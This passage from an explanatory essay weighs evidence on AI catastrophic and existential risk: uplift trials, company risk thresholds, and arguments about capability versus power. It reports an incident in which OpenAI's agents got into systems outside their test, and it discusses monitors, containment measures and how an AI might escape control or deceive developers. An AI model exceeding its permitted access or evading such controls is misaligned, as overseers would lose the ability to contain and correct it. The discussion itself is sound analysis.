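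A trial that finds "no significant uplift" may still have missed a real one. Suppose a trial gives a model to half of its roughly 150 participants, and 5% of those without it succeed. If the model doubled the success rate to 10%, the trial would miss the effect about four times out of five. When few people succeed at a task even with help, only a much larger trial can rule out an increase that might matter for a dangerous task.

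The models in the trial also date from mid-2025, and no one has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial tested novices, so it can't show whether a model would help a trained team, which is what Anthropic's threshold for new weapons requires. The biology trial is consistent with the cyber tests because the model carried out the simulated attack itself on a computer, while a person in the trial had to carry out the model's advice by hand.

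### Why this doesn't settle existential risk

The thresholds concern harms much smaller than extinction. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Humanity has survived many events on that scale, so Astra's Critical rating is not a finding that Astra could end civilisation. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, with existential threats as one example, so the companies' terms aren't interchangeable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses alongside its older framework, says that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

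Staying below every threshold doesn't prove a model safe either, because the frameworks cover only the routes to disaster that someone has thought of. OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other conditions, the relevant capability can be measured. The frameworks also change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

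To show that language models pose no existential threat, someone would have to rule out every route to one, for future models as well as present ones. The cyber tests, the July incident and the biology trial don't establish that they do pose one, because none of them shows how a model's abilities could lead to an outcome that people couldn't prevent.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that discussions of catastrophe often overlook the difference between a system's capability and its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A mediocre program that controls a dam has more power than a chess program that beats every human. A system's power depends on the access, money and authority people give it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit these even as systems become more capable.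 They recommend familiar methods such as monitoring, fail-safes, and giving each program only the permissions it needs.

They make a similar argument about misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a shop from a fraudster, so they think the main defences should be elsewhere, for example in email filters. If they are right, a high capability score is weak evidence of catastrophe, because people can intervene at many points between the model and the harm. They thus reach a reassuring conclusion without having to claim, as the Bath announcement did, that models can't gain new abilities.

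The main difficulty is that some capabilities are ways of getting power. A program that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems may be able to gain access that nobody gave it, and in July OpenAI's agents did get into systems outside their test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a failure of containment, which better containment can fix. OpenAI says it took such measures in August for Astra, which was not involved in the incident, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and monitors that can interrupt risky actions. But OpenAI had also intended the July agents to stay inside their test. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and Astra's skills as signs that the risks are growing.

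People may also hand over power willingly, because it is convenient or profitable. One threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* reflects this. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act on their own and to deceive. A model with the same abilities but no such access would not meet the threshold. Anthropic expects systems to meet it first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how developers train its successors and what evidence they see about its safety.

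Altman and Brockman doubt that people can keep control indefinitely. As InfoCom reports, they argue that even a system fully aligned with human intentions could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They offer this as a reason for limits, not as something they have measured. Their view is nearly the opposite of the Bath argument, which holds that a system that does only what people ask stays under control. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can restrict what a system has access to without understanding how it thinks, much as a bank can limit what an employee may sign. That works as long as the system can't get around the restrictions.
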